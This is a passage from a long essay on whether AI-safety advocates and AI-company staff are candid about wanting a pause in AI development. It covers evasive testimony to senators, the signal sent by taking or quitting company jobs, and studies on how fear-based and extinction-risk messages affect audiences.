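Other people did hold something like the belief. The commenter evhub, who had defended responsible scaling policies, said he would "absolutely" press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for fifty years. He hadn't exactly been hiding this view. Eli Tyre pointed out that evhub's post on those policies had opened by praising the campaign for a pause.

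Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went further that same year. He saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within a few years. If it did, he wrote, the world could not realistically have adequate protections ready in time. He added that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". But it was not up to him, and he had tried to work on proposals that would make sense even to people who disagreed with him about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

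Karnofsky's statement supports both sides. It confirms that someone near the centre of the community wanted a pause while working on something else. But he also said so in public and gave his reasons, which is all that candour requires.

Public statements don't show how many others kept quiet about their beliefs. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations that readers couldn't check. Tyre gave them some support. He had recently talked to a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating a grant, and believed many of them were leaving out views that sounded too extreme. But he was mostly describing their fears of an AI takeover, and a person can fear a takeover without wanting a halt.

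Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano, thought the post had broken an important rule of argument, that one shouldn't accuse people of bad faith without very strong evidence. In his view, such accusations stop discussion because nobody can then take the accused person's words at face value. He saw little evidence in the post that Christiano was hiding anything.

Neyman also drew attention to a truck that ControlAI, then an anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies, had hired to circle Parliament Square in London. It played a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and of doom from all causes at about 50%. Since Christiano had said this on video, he had not been silent about the danger. The campaign, however, had not told the public who was behind it. It soon updated its website to name its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked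 at Leahy's company, Conjecture. Neyman had asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection they had with the campaign, because people who try to change policy should say who they are, particularly when they attack those who disagree with them. Filan objected that this argument would count against all anonymous political speech, which people may want for good reasons, such as avoiding unfair retaliation. He has a point, but it is reasonable to hold people who demand candour to the same standard.

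### Stating the danger and endorsing a halt

The estimates on the truck concerned how dangerous AI is, but Leahy and Alfour were asking Christiano to say that development should stop. evhub argued that asking people to state the danger is separate from asking them to call for a stop. He thought people should clearly state that they see a risk of catastrophe, but not that they should all say they wanted a pause, partly because he doubted that a generic pause would be good policy. He argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was real. In his view, pressure on them to endorse degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy, had hurt it, even though magically halving consumption would probably solve the problem.

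The comparison works well for a researcher who studies how models behave. She may know a great deal about the danger and very little about treaties, and a lawmaker loses nothing if she keeps her amateur opinion of treaties to herself. It works less well for someone who is already recommending a policy. If an adviser urges a lawmaker to support responsible scaling policies, the lawmaker will naturally assume that she has told him the best option she knows of, or at least that she would mention a much better one.

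Collman suggested that people and organisations state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently pushing for. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of the post signed Leahy and Gabe, a commenter called Daniel gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. He wrote that this is not remotely dishonest unless the person is dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20.

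The same norm applies to phrases that imply more than they state. Collman thought the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" suggested that a pause was not a sensible aim, although ARC Evals had offered no argument against one. Greenblatt first replied that calling something a pragmatic middle ground doesn't imply there are no better options. He then softened this and agreed that ARC Evals should have noted its conclusion was not entirely obvious.

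Collman wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that many experts think a halt would be ideal, and that their only objections are about whether it is achievable. *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* quotes this as a clear and constructive version of the complaint. He argued that if proposal after proposal leaves out the ideal, policymakers won't learn that it exists, and a halt becomes less likely.

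But stating one's ideal is harder than it sounds. Greenblatt pointed out that the kind of pause matters a great deal, since stopping companies from training larger models is very different from shutting down chip production. Seth Herd said many serious safety people believe that the world should shut down AI development but can't, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. He said they honestly don't know what to advocate, and that a person who speaks in public doesn't get many words.

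Richard Ngo asked about using "in an ideal world" instead of "in a saner world." One reader replied that calling something ideal presents it as out of reach, so nobody is to blame for missing it, while "in a sane world" implies that people are behaving badly and could stop. An advocate who thinks the obstacles are real and nobody's fault should probably choose Ngo's version. Either version takes only a sentence, so brevity is a poor reason to leave out the ideal altogether.

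### Campaigning on a lesser worry

Stating both the ideal and the current aim is harder when the two concern different dangers. Tyre gave the example of people who argue for regulating advanced AI because someone could use it to design a biological weapon. He believed that most of them sincerely feared this but feared an AI takeover more, and that they talked about weapons because lawmakers found them easier to take seriously.

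Tyre found it disturbing that officials who might still be able to act were taking advice from people who expected AI to transform the planet within years but didn't say so for fear of losing credibility. He did not call this lying. The danger to their credibility is real, and people in politics leave a great deal unsaid.

How much the omission matters depends on whether the same measures would address both dangers. A law that requires companies to test their most capable models before release might help with both. A lawmaker who votes for it because of biological weapons gets what he was promised, and is unlikely to feel cheated when he learns that his adviser had another reason. A law that makes laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA helps prevent biological weapons but does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. If he votes for that law and believes he has dealt with the worst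 dangers of AI, his adviser has let him make a serious mistake about what remains to be done.

The deepfake campaign that Habryka criticised is a more extreme case of the same problem, because most rules about faked videos have even less to do with preventing extinction. In either case the campaigner can avoid the problem by adding that another AI risk worries her more. She will sometimes lose a listener by saying so, but if the reason she gives for a law justifies passing it, it still does after she has said this.

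Campaigners may also misjudge what their listeners are willing to hear. In his essay on courage, Nate Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could begin within about three years.

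### Evading a direct question

People who defend this kind of silence often add that they would answer honestly if asked, and in 2023 a senator did ask. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, as one of three witnesses at a hearing on 8 March. Near the end, the chairman, Gary Peters, mentioned experts' catastrophic projections and asked what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny replied that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question. He then listed steps the government could take whether the technology was near or far, such as requiring outside tests and audits.

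Commenters on Leahy and Alfour's post disagreed about Matheny's "I don't know" answer to Peters. Tyre had proposed that a person lies if, when asked point-blank, they imply that the risk of a takeover is lower than they privately think. Habryka said Matheny seemed to have done that, but was unsure whether to call it a lie. Tyre was also unsure, because Peters had asked about the state of the world and Matheny could have been describing what anyone can know about it. But Tyre thought the answer was misleading at best if Matheny believed what Tyre expected him to believe. evhub found the answer disappointing but thought calling it a lie was a stretch.

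Arthur Conmy watched the recording and thought Habryka was being uncharitable, because Peters had finished by asking how fast things were moving and when the harder problems might arrive. On that reading, Matheny was unsure about the timing. Ben Pace pointed out that Peters had used the word "apocalyptic", and that the other two witnesses had understood him and played down the possibility. Pace thought Matheny had avoided the question, which he called hiding rather than lying. Conmy largely changed his mind and agreed that Matheny seemed to have left out the risk on purpose.

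None of them knew what Matheny believed, so none could show that he had deceived anybody. Almost anyone asked to forecast something unprecedented can truthfully say "I don't know", even someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in three, which is why the answer works so well as an evasion. Matheny also gave it after two witnesses had made light of the danger, so a senator could easily have taken it as mild agreement with them.

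Tyre sketched a better answer, in which Matheny would have said that such forecasting is very difficult and that he could not speak with confidence, but that after following the subject for years he found the catastrophic concerns credible. That answer is barely longer than the one he gave and expresses just as much uncertainty. Tyre advised anyone who might face such a question to prepare an answer that is true to their beliefs and that they could give without losing their job. A witness who would rather not answer can also say so openly and let the senator draw his own conclusions.

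A follow-up question can also help. At another Senate hearing that May, Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal connected this with jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, remarked that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which was still much milder than his old statement.

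### The case for courage and the people inside the companies

In 2025, Soares urged people who fear AI, perhaps most of all those who work in policy, to say what they believe plainly, often and without embarrassment. He did not accuse anyone of lying. He argued that listeners notice shame and treat a fear as disreputable if the speaker seems to think it is. He also argued that advocates need not sound like a fringe, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have voiced the same concern.

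His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes he hears are unlikely to be typical. An official who shares an advocate's fears will say so at dinner, but according to Tyre, a congressional staffer who thinks a visitor is a fool will be polite and laugh about it later with colleagues. Tyre had heard second-hand of at least one person in Washington who lost standing by admitting to a fear of superintelligence. He also described policy workers who worry that a clumsy newcomer will discredit a good proposal before anyone competent can present it. He thought this danger was real, but also that worry about it had led people to press others to keep quiet.

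People who call speaking up "courage" or silence "cowardice" assume that the quiet person agrees with them and lacks only the nerve to say so. Soares's advice is sound for people who share his fears, as long as nobody treats a mild statement as proof that the speaker is afraid to say more.

Later in 2025, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* extended the demand to researchers inside AI companies. It argued that those who had joined to make the technology safer, and who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, should say so publicly. Some refused. One can refuse consistently, as evhub had shown two years earlier when he said he would press the fifty-year button but didn't think it very important to get everyone to declare the same. He had disclosed his own view and denied only that everyone else must.

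A researcher who discloses nothing is in a weaker position, but her reasons may have little to do with cowardice. She may have based her opinion on test results she promised to keep confidential, like the commenter who could not share what he knew from work. Outsiders also know that employees seldom criticise their employer in public, so they should read less into her silence than the senator read into his adviser's. This excuses only silence. It does not excuse giving cheerful interviews about her company's safety record while privately wanting the whole field shut down, because her listeners would then have every reason to think she is content.

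By 2026 some insiders had become much more outspoken. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, and he unilaterally committed Anthropic to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Three years earlier, Leahy and Alfour had complained that Amodei was using his company's scaling policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

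So insiders as a group no longer stay silent about going too fast, if they ever did. But the original complaint could still apply to someone who privately wants a halt and publicly supports pacing. That person is doing what Leahy and Alfour objected to in 2023, with a different moderate policy. And as it becomes safer to speak, listeners will reasonably expect more people to do so. In the senator's calculation, that makes silence stronger evidence that the adviser doesn't want a halt, so an adviser who does want one misleads him more by keeping quiet.

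### From words to work

Candour required only a sentence or two from the people in these disputes. Leahy and Alfour told their opponents that proving them wrong would be very easy, since anyone who wanted AGI progress to stop could "just write this publicly". Karnofsky did much the same for a pause and kept working on other proposals. An engineer on the safety team could likewise tell anyone interested that she thinks this technology may kill everyone, and that she is spending the year on the repair because people are using the model now. Nobody who hears this will take her choice of work to mean that she is unworried about the future.

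Leahy and Alfour hoped for more than statements, however. They imagined safety organisations and company staff first saying openly that AGI progress should stop, then coordinating against whoever kept racing, agreeing on a plan, and "relentlessly optimis[ing]" for it in public. Someone could take the early steps out of honesty but still need another reason, such as a belief that the plan would work, to take the last, which concerns how people spend their time rather than what they say. Others think that honesty also requires the last step, and that a person who announces a mortal danger and then goes back to routine repairs has not really been candid about it.

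## Whether one's choice of job and project must express alarm

An engineer who says that AI may kill everyone and then goes back to her repairs has told her listeners the truth. Some critics think she also retracts the warning, because people judge how worried she is by what she does. They say that if she works for a company building the technology, her listeners will conclude that the danger is tolerable, and she should expect them to.

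### What people infer from a job

People judge danger by watching each other. In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) recall an old experiment in which smoke entered a room, and people were likely to assume that it wasn't urgent if the others present did nothing. They suggest that an advocate who takes no action may accidentally give the same impression. A researcher who warns of extinction while working for a company that is racing towards it is doing something odder than failing to act, since she thinks her employer may be helping to cause the danger.

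Critics of safety work inside AI companies add that it helps the companies in ways their safety researchers may not intend. When lawmakers ask whether a company takes safety seriously, it can point to these researchers and perhaps avoid stricter rules. A respected safety team also helps it recruit idealistic engineers who would otherwise hesitate to join a company competing to build more powerful AI, and many of them will end up making its models more capable. Careers advisers can add to this effect by listing the companies' engineering jobs alongside their safety jobs as ways to reduce the risk from AI.

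Holly Elmore runs Pause AI US, which campaigns for an indefinite global halt to the development of more advanced AI. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview from early 2024, she defends protest as a way of communicating the risk correctly. She accepts that safety researchers had understandable reasons for getting close to the companies. For about ten years, she says, politicians would have thought them crazy, so they tried to solve the technical problem themselves and to influence the people building AI. But after ChatGPT let ordinary people imagine the danger, she says, they were confused to find safety researchers "so in bed with the companies". She compares this to climate activists and oil executives dating and going to the same parties. She argues that a protest outside a company's office makes it obvious who is on which side.

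She concludes that people who are really concerned about AI safety don't work for these companies. She was disappointed when safety staff at OpenAI joined in posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, although she partly understood their reasons. Her case against the posts is stronger than her case against the jobs, because a slogan that hundreds of colleagues post together in support of their chief executive is very close to a statement, whereas no convention makes taking a job an assertion.

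Protests can be misread too. Elmore's first, with 25 people outside Meta's building in San Francisco, attracted more journalists than she had expected, but she suspected that many of them already had things to say about Meta. For a protest at OpenAI that February, she planned to put the company's new work for the Pentagon at the top of the press release, but she told her interviewer that she had really chosen OpenAI because it led the field. Someone who read only the press release would have thought the protesters were mainly worried about military AI, so they would have needed to explain themselves about as much as a safety researcher at OpenAI does.

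It is also hard to say how much alarm one's work would have to express. If the engineer must resign because staying looks calm, then perhaps she must also protest, since a quiet resignation looks fairly calm too. Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people respond to climate advocates, met the same difficulty when she advised advocates to cut their own emissions. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, she calls this a slippery slope, because there is always more that a person could do.

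### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith had this objection in mind when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025. He thought the move would perhaps inevitably give some false impression of approval, but that the impression was partly accurate, because he was more comfortable with Anthropic's attitude to safety than with some competitors'.

He tried to correct the rest by publishing his disagreements. He thought he was much more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong ends than was typical at Anthropic, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He believed that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that no company would be allowed to try in a wiser and better coordinated world. The only viable justification he saw for trying was that someone else would do it anyway.

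He chose the job for its expected benefit. Anthropic wanted help with the document that sets out Claude's character, and he thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work. He acknowledged a serious argument against it, that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey such documents, however well written. He still thought it was worth trying, partly because he would learn how a leading company really operates.

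He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could study frightening behaviour in its models, share the evidence and support sensible regulation, and he felt worse about a world without it. But he warned that this comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He was less sure than he wanted to be. He didn't think the decision depended on the answer, though, because a person can do good work at a company that does harm overall. One common worry is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and he accepted that he was adding to this problem.

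Carlsmith had also arranged that Anthropic would approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write about anything else, including AI risk, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### Who sees the correction

Carlsmith's post is long, and far more people will hear about his job than will read the post. Whether it corrects a false impression depends on whether the people who have that impression read it.

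Elmore's *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"* quotes Mordechai Rorvig, a journalist who had read Carlsmith's post. Rorvig had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding, but Elmore's one-word verdict, "Sellout", made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He still knew what Carlsmith believed, and even quoted the sentence about AI destroying the future of the human species. Elmore had made him doubt whether a man with those beliefs should take that job. Carlsmith's disclosure had therefore succeeded as far as honesty was concerned, though not everyone approved of his choice.

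People who hear of Carlsmith's move without reading his post are easier to mislead, but most of those who care where he works are in or near his field and can easily find out what he thinks. He could reach more of the people who won't read a post of several thousand words by adding a sentence to his professional biography or signing a public statement. One reader asked why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to think harder about the public support condition and might still sign.

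Most of the public has never heard of Carlsmith. They may know only that Anthropic employs many people who worry about safety, and take comfort from that. His post can't reach them, but his own job hardly affects their impression, which comes from hundreds of hires. Even if each of those employees were candid with everyone who asked, the public could still end up with the wrong idea. The company is in a better position to correct that impression. A commenter on Carlsmith's post observed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, but that these views did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. He suggested that the employees press its policy team about this, which would probably do more to inform the public than another personal essay.

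### Why people believe a sacrifice

A sceptic may doubt even the readers' version of events, since anyone can write a post. People are more easily convinced by a costly signal, an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who didn't mean it.

1. Some employees of an AI company are truly alarmed. Others are pretenders who would like people to think they are alarmed, perhaps because they enjoy the attention.
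2. Each would gain something if the public believed them. Call the gain *b*.
3. Each would pay a price, *c*, for resigning in protest.
4. The alarmed employee resigns if *c* < *b* for her. The pretender stays if *c* > *b* for him.
5. If both conditions hold, only alarmed people resign, and an audience that understands the price can believe them.

The same sacrifice can be a smaller loss for the alarmed employee than for the one pretending to be alarmed. Suppose each would forfeit $2 million in shares. If the alarmed employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will make the money useless, it is worth only $1 million to her in expectation. The pretender expects to enjoy the full $2 million. The alarmed employee may also gain more from being believed, because she thinks it could help save lives.

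But if resigning is good evidence of alarm, it doesn't follow that staying is good evidence of calm. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff are gravely alarmed. In a given year 5% of them resign in protest, as do 0.1% of everyone else. The probability that someone who resigns in protest is alarmed is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 96%.

For someone who stays, it is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.999) ≈ 29%,

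which is almost exactly where it started. Most alarmed people stay, so staying says very little. If half of the alarmed staff resigned every year, the figure for those who stayed would drop to about 18%.

Elmore wants protests to attach a stigma to jobs at OpenAI, because she knows people there who would never have joined if there had been one. If she succeeded, fewer alarmed people would take such jobs, and outsiders would have better grounds for assuming that the people who took them were relaxed about the danger. Outsiders have a reason not to assume this now, because, as Elmore herself complains, so many leading safety researchers work at these companies.

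Words that require no sacrifice can also be believable if people punish those who misuse them. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes a model in which two people want to cooperate, but one of them may not follow a moral norm he professes. If others blame false signals severely enough, people no longer benefit from sending them and send honest ones instead. Carlsmith gave up nothing comparable to a resignation when he published his post, but he would lose a good deal of his reputation if he turned out to have made up his fears, and readers can take that into account.

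### Resignations and hunger strikes

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it would not take back such shares, but he had no assurance of this when he refused, so nobody could sensibly doubt that his concern was sincere. However, much of the coverage was about the agreements, so many readers will have learned mainly that OpenAI tried to silence people who left.

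Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was easier to understand than Kokotajlo's, because the public heard about his sacrifice and his warning together and didn't need exit agreements explained. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he had left before his equity vested and was warning that AI could kill all humans. Kokotajlo had risked money he had already earned, while Coxon gave up money he would have received if he had stayed.

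The hunger strikers of September 2025 risked their health. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, the host of The Inside View, did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a smaller demand, that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met their demands.

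The hunger strikers plainly meant what they said. But making a sacrifice for a belief shows only that the belief is sincere, and the strikers had no inside knowledge of either company. Kokotajlo and Coxon had seen how their employers worked, so their sincerity was more informative. Even so, a sincere insider can be wrong about the future, and a colleague who saw the same things may have stayed because he drew a different conclusion.

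The audience also has to interpret the sacrifice correctly. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who was by then working at Anthropic, what level of capability would lead the company to halt development. Speaking only for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company and the evidence of danger was unclear, much would depend on what stopping could achieve. People might conclude that the danger was serious, or they might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. Even if a company gave up billions, people might think it was seeking publicity.

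### Climate researchers with large carbon footprints

Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested how audiences react to a scientist whose conduct contradicts her advice. When Attari gave a seminar on energy use, a member of the audience asked why he should listen to someone who had flown there. She thought the flight was irrelevant to her findings, and the three researchers set out to learn whether the public agreed.

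Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes a study published that year, in which researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans online. Each person read about a leading climate researcher who advises an audience to fly less and use less energy at home. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about the speaker's own habits, then measured his credibility with six questions, on a scale from −1 to +1. He scored 0.55 on average when a question from the audience revealed that he used little energy at home, and 0.00 when it revealed that he used a lot.

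His flying bothered people less than his house did, perhaps because they saw flying as part of his job. Buying carbon offsets only partly helped him.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the comparison with 3,646 people. This time the speaker also recommended one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. His credibility was 0.51 when he had a low-energy home and 0.07 when he had a high-energy one. But one of the six credibility questions asked whether his behaviour was consistent with his advice, which was what the researchers had varied. Even if everyone had moved from full agreement to full disagreement on that question, it would have accounted for only 0.33 of the 0.44 drop, so people must have marked him down on other questions too.

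It lowered their support for his policies much less. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he lived extravagantly. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. So listeners can think considerably less of an advocate while hardly changing their minds about what he recommends.

In a further experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described speakers who had reduced their carbon footprints. One had kept his large house but put in efficient light bulbs and turned down the heating. Another had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels. Both were about as credible as a speaker with a low footprint, although the first had given up very little. This is some evidence against the view that only a large sacrifice will convince people.

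Sparkman and Attari then tested whether an exemplary life is better still. They recruited 2,362 people, excluded 158 whose answers looked suspect, and had the rest read about Katherine Branner, either an expert giving a talk or a neighbour, who recommends a renewable energy programme. She never flew and ate no meat or cheese in the highly sustainable version, and only cut back in the somewhat sustainable one.

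| Branner's way of life | Credibility as expert (−1 to +1) | Credibility as neighbour (−1 to +1) | Interest in programme, expert (1 to 5) | Interest in programme, neighbour (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

People judged inconsistency more harshly in an expert than in a neighbour, but they gave no extra credit for perfection. If anything, they were slightly less interested in the programme when the expert behaved perfectly, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

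The participants all read about imaginary people, and they were on average younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. Indiana University noted that nobody knew whether the effects last or whether lawmakers respond the same way. Applying the results to AI also takes some care, because the climate researcher breaks the rule he urges on his audience, whereas Carlsmith is not urging his readers to stay out of AI companies. He supports restrictions that would bind his own employer, much as a person with a large house might support a carbon tax. But helping a company that you think may destroy humanity is far more serious than wasting energy at home.

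The speaker with the large house also gave no reason for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues at Yale that suggest an admission would have helped him. They found that people assume someone who condemns bad conduct is virtuous, and resent him when they learn that he does it too. But if he condemns the conduct and admits that he sometimes does it, they think no worse of him than of someone who does it and says nothing. Admitting to an unrelated fault does not help, because it doesn't correct the false impression.

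So an AI researcher who wants to avoid seeming a hypocrite should talk about her own employer, as Carlsmith did. Criticising the industry in general would not be enough. But talking about her employer won't necessarily persuade people that she is right to work there. Jordan's participants forgave the hypocrisy but still disapproved of the conduct. Similarly, someone who thinks it is wrong to work at Anthropic can agree with all of Carlsmith's post and still think so.

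### Dishonest, imprudent or neither

A mismatch between belief and work is dishonest when the person uses the job to mislead. Suppose a company offers a well-known critic a grand safety title, mainly to reassure regulators, and she accepts although she believes they should not be reassured. If she goes along with this purpose, she is deceiving them, just as Kant's man with the luggage deceives people. She would also be deceiving someone if she took a harmless job to hide her alarm from them. But an employee who takes a job for the work, and tells people what she thinks of the danger, is not trying to make anyone believe something false. Honesty may require her to correct a misunderstanding she can foresee, but a few sentences are usually enough.

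When Elmore calls Carlsmith a "sellout", she makes a different accusation, that he gave up his principles for money or comfort. His decision to accept shares in Anthropic gives this accusation some support. He admitted that they might bias him and that his reasons for taking them were partly selfish, though he said he would keep reconsidering. She also thinks that safety staff at these companies are not pursuing anything that would make AI safe, so the world would lose little if they left. If she is right about that, Carlsmith has made a bad choice, but he has not lied by making it.

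An honest choice can still be imprudent because it damages the advocate's credibility, which matters most for someone whose main contribution is persuading the public. A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that owning shares might make an employee more persuasive to colleagues, since she could say that a safety measure would cost her money too. He thought outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest and often assume that its staff talk about extinction because it is good for business. An engineer who spends her days repairing safeguards and never speaks in public has little of this credibility to lose. For her the mismatch may be neither dishonest nor imprudent, and she can keep the job if it does enough good. A researcher who expects to testify before lawmakers next year has more reason to leave before then.

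## What alarming messages achieve and what they cost

An employee who resigns so that she can testify freely and a safety team that gives up a year of repairs to demonstrate a flaw are both betting that alarming people will do some good. A fair amount of research is relevant to whether it does, but most of the studies are about health and climate change, and very few follow people after they fill out a questionnaire.

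### Fear and a feasible response

Psychologists call a message that tries to frighten people into taking its advice a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 samples, 27,372 people in all, that compared people who saw a more frightening message with a comparison group. On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. This modest effect puts the average person who saw such a message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Results varied a lot between studies, but the analysis found no kind of message or audience for which fear reliably backfired.

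Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended step, or that the step would protect them. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Messages that asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, also did better than those that asked for an ongoing one. Very frightening messages seemed to do no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. The first two comparisons are mostly between different studies, so the messages may have differed in other ways too.

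This is a problem for someone who warns of extinction. A campaigner who asks a voter to write to her member of parliament can't honestly promise that the letter will stop a superintelligence, the way a leaflet about tetanus can promise that an injection prevents the disease. The safety team is better placed because it can show lawmakers the flaw, tell them that it knows how to fix it, and propose a rule that would make companies fix such flaws. The team had to tell lawmakers about the fix anyway to avoid deceiving them, and doing so probably makes the demonstration more persuasive.

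Much of this evidence has little to do with politics. About four in five of the samples concerned health, where the advice is usually about people's own behavior. The 13 samples on the environment and society had an average effect of 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Good evidence on behaviour is scarce even in health. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a systematic review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Individual messages can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that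 vaccines cause autism. Some psychologists still think fear appeals work only in rare cases, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back several decades.

### Messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 but lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests.

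Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, such talk lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. People remained more worried about present harms than about extinction throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments can't show whether headlines about extinction draw money or regulators' time away from present harms. The published effects on belief also don't show that anyone would act on those beliefs.

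Two later studies measured willingness to act, and messages about extinction did badly in both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last. In Britain, the research group Social Change Lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, extinction was again the least mobilising theme, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act.

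A ranking can't show that the message at the bottom is useless, because one has to come last even if all eighteen work. People are also poor judges of what would get them to sign a petition, and nobody in the American study had to sign one. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and a single odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues favour mobilising people around everyday concerns, which is another reason to want an independent replication. Still, the British trial used a different design and produced the same result about extinction.

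They explain the poor results partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and they suspect that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers this defence. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions of that theory and found support for none of them. Their figures do give Trippenbach's side some support, however. Among studies that measured the outcome on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, and those without it 0.34. The messages differed in more than one word, and those containing "death" still had a positive average effect, so this suggests at most that mentioning death weakens a warning.

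People may also react differently when someone spends an hour explaining the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026 where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

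| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, while none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, no control group heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Soares also co-wrote the study. The results suggest that a long explanation can change the views of interested newcomers, but nobody yet knows how to generalise the size of the effect.

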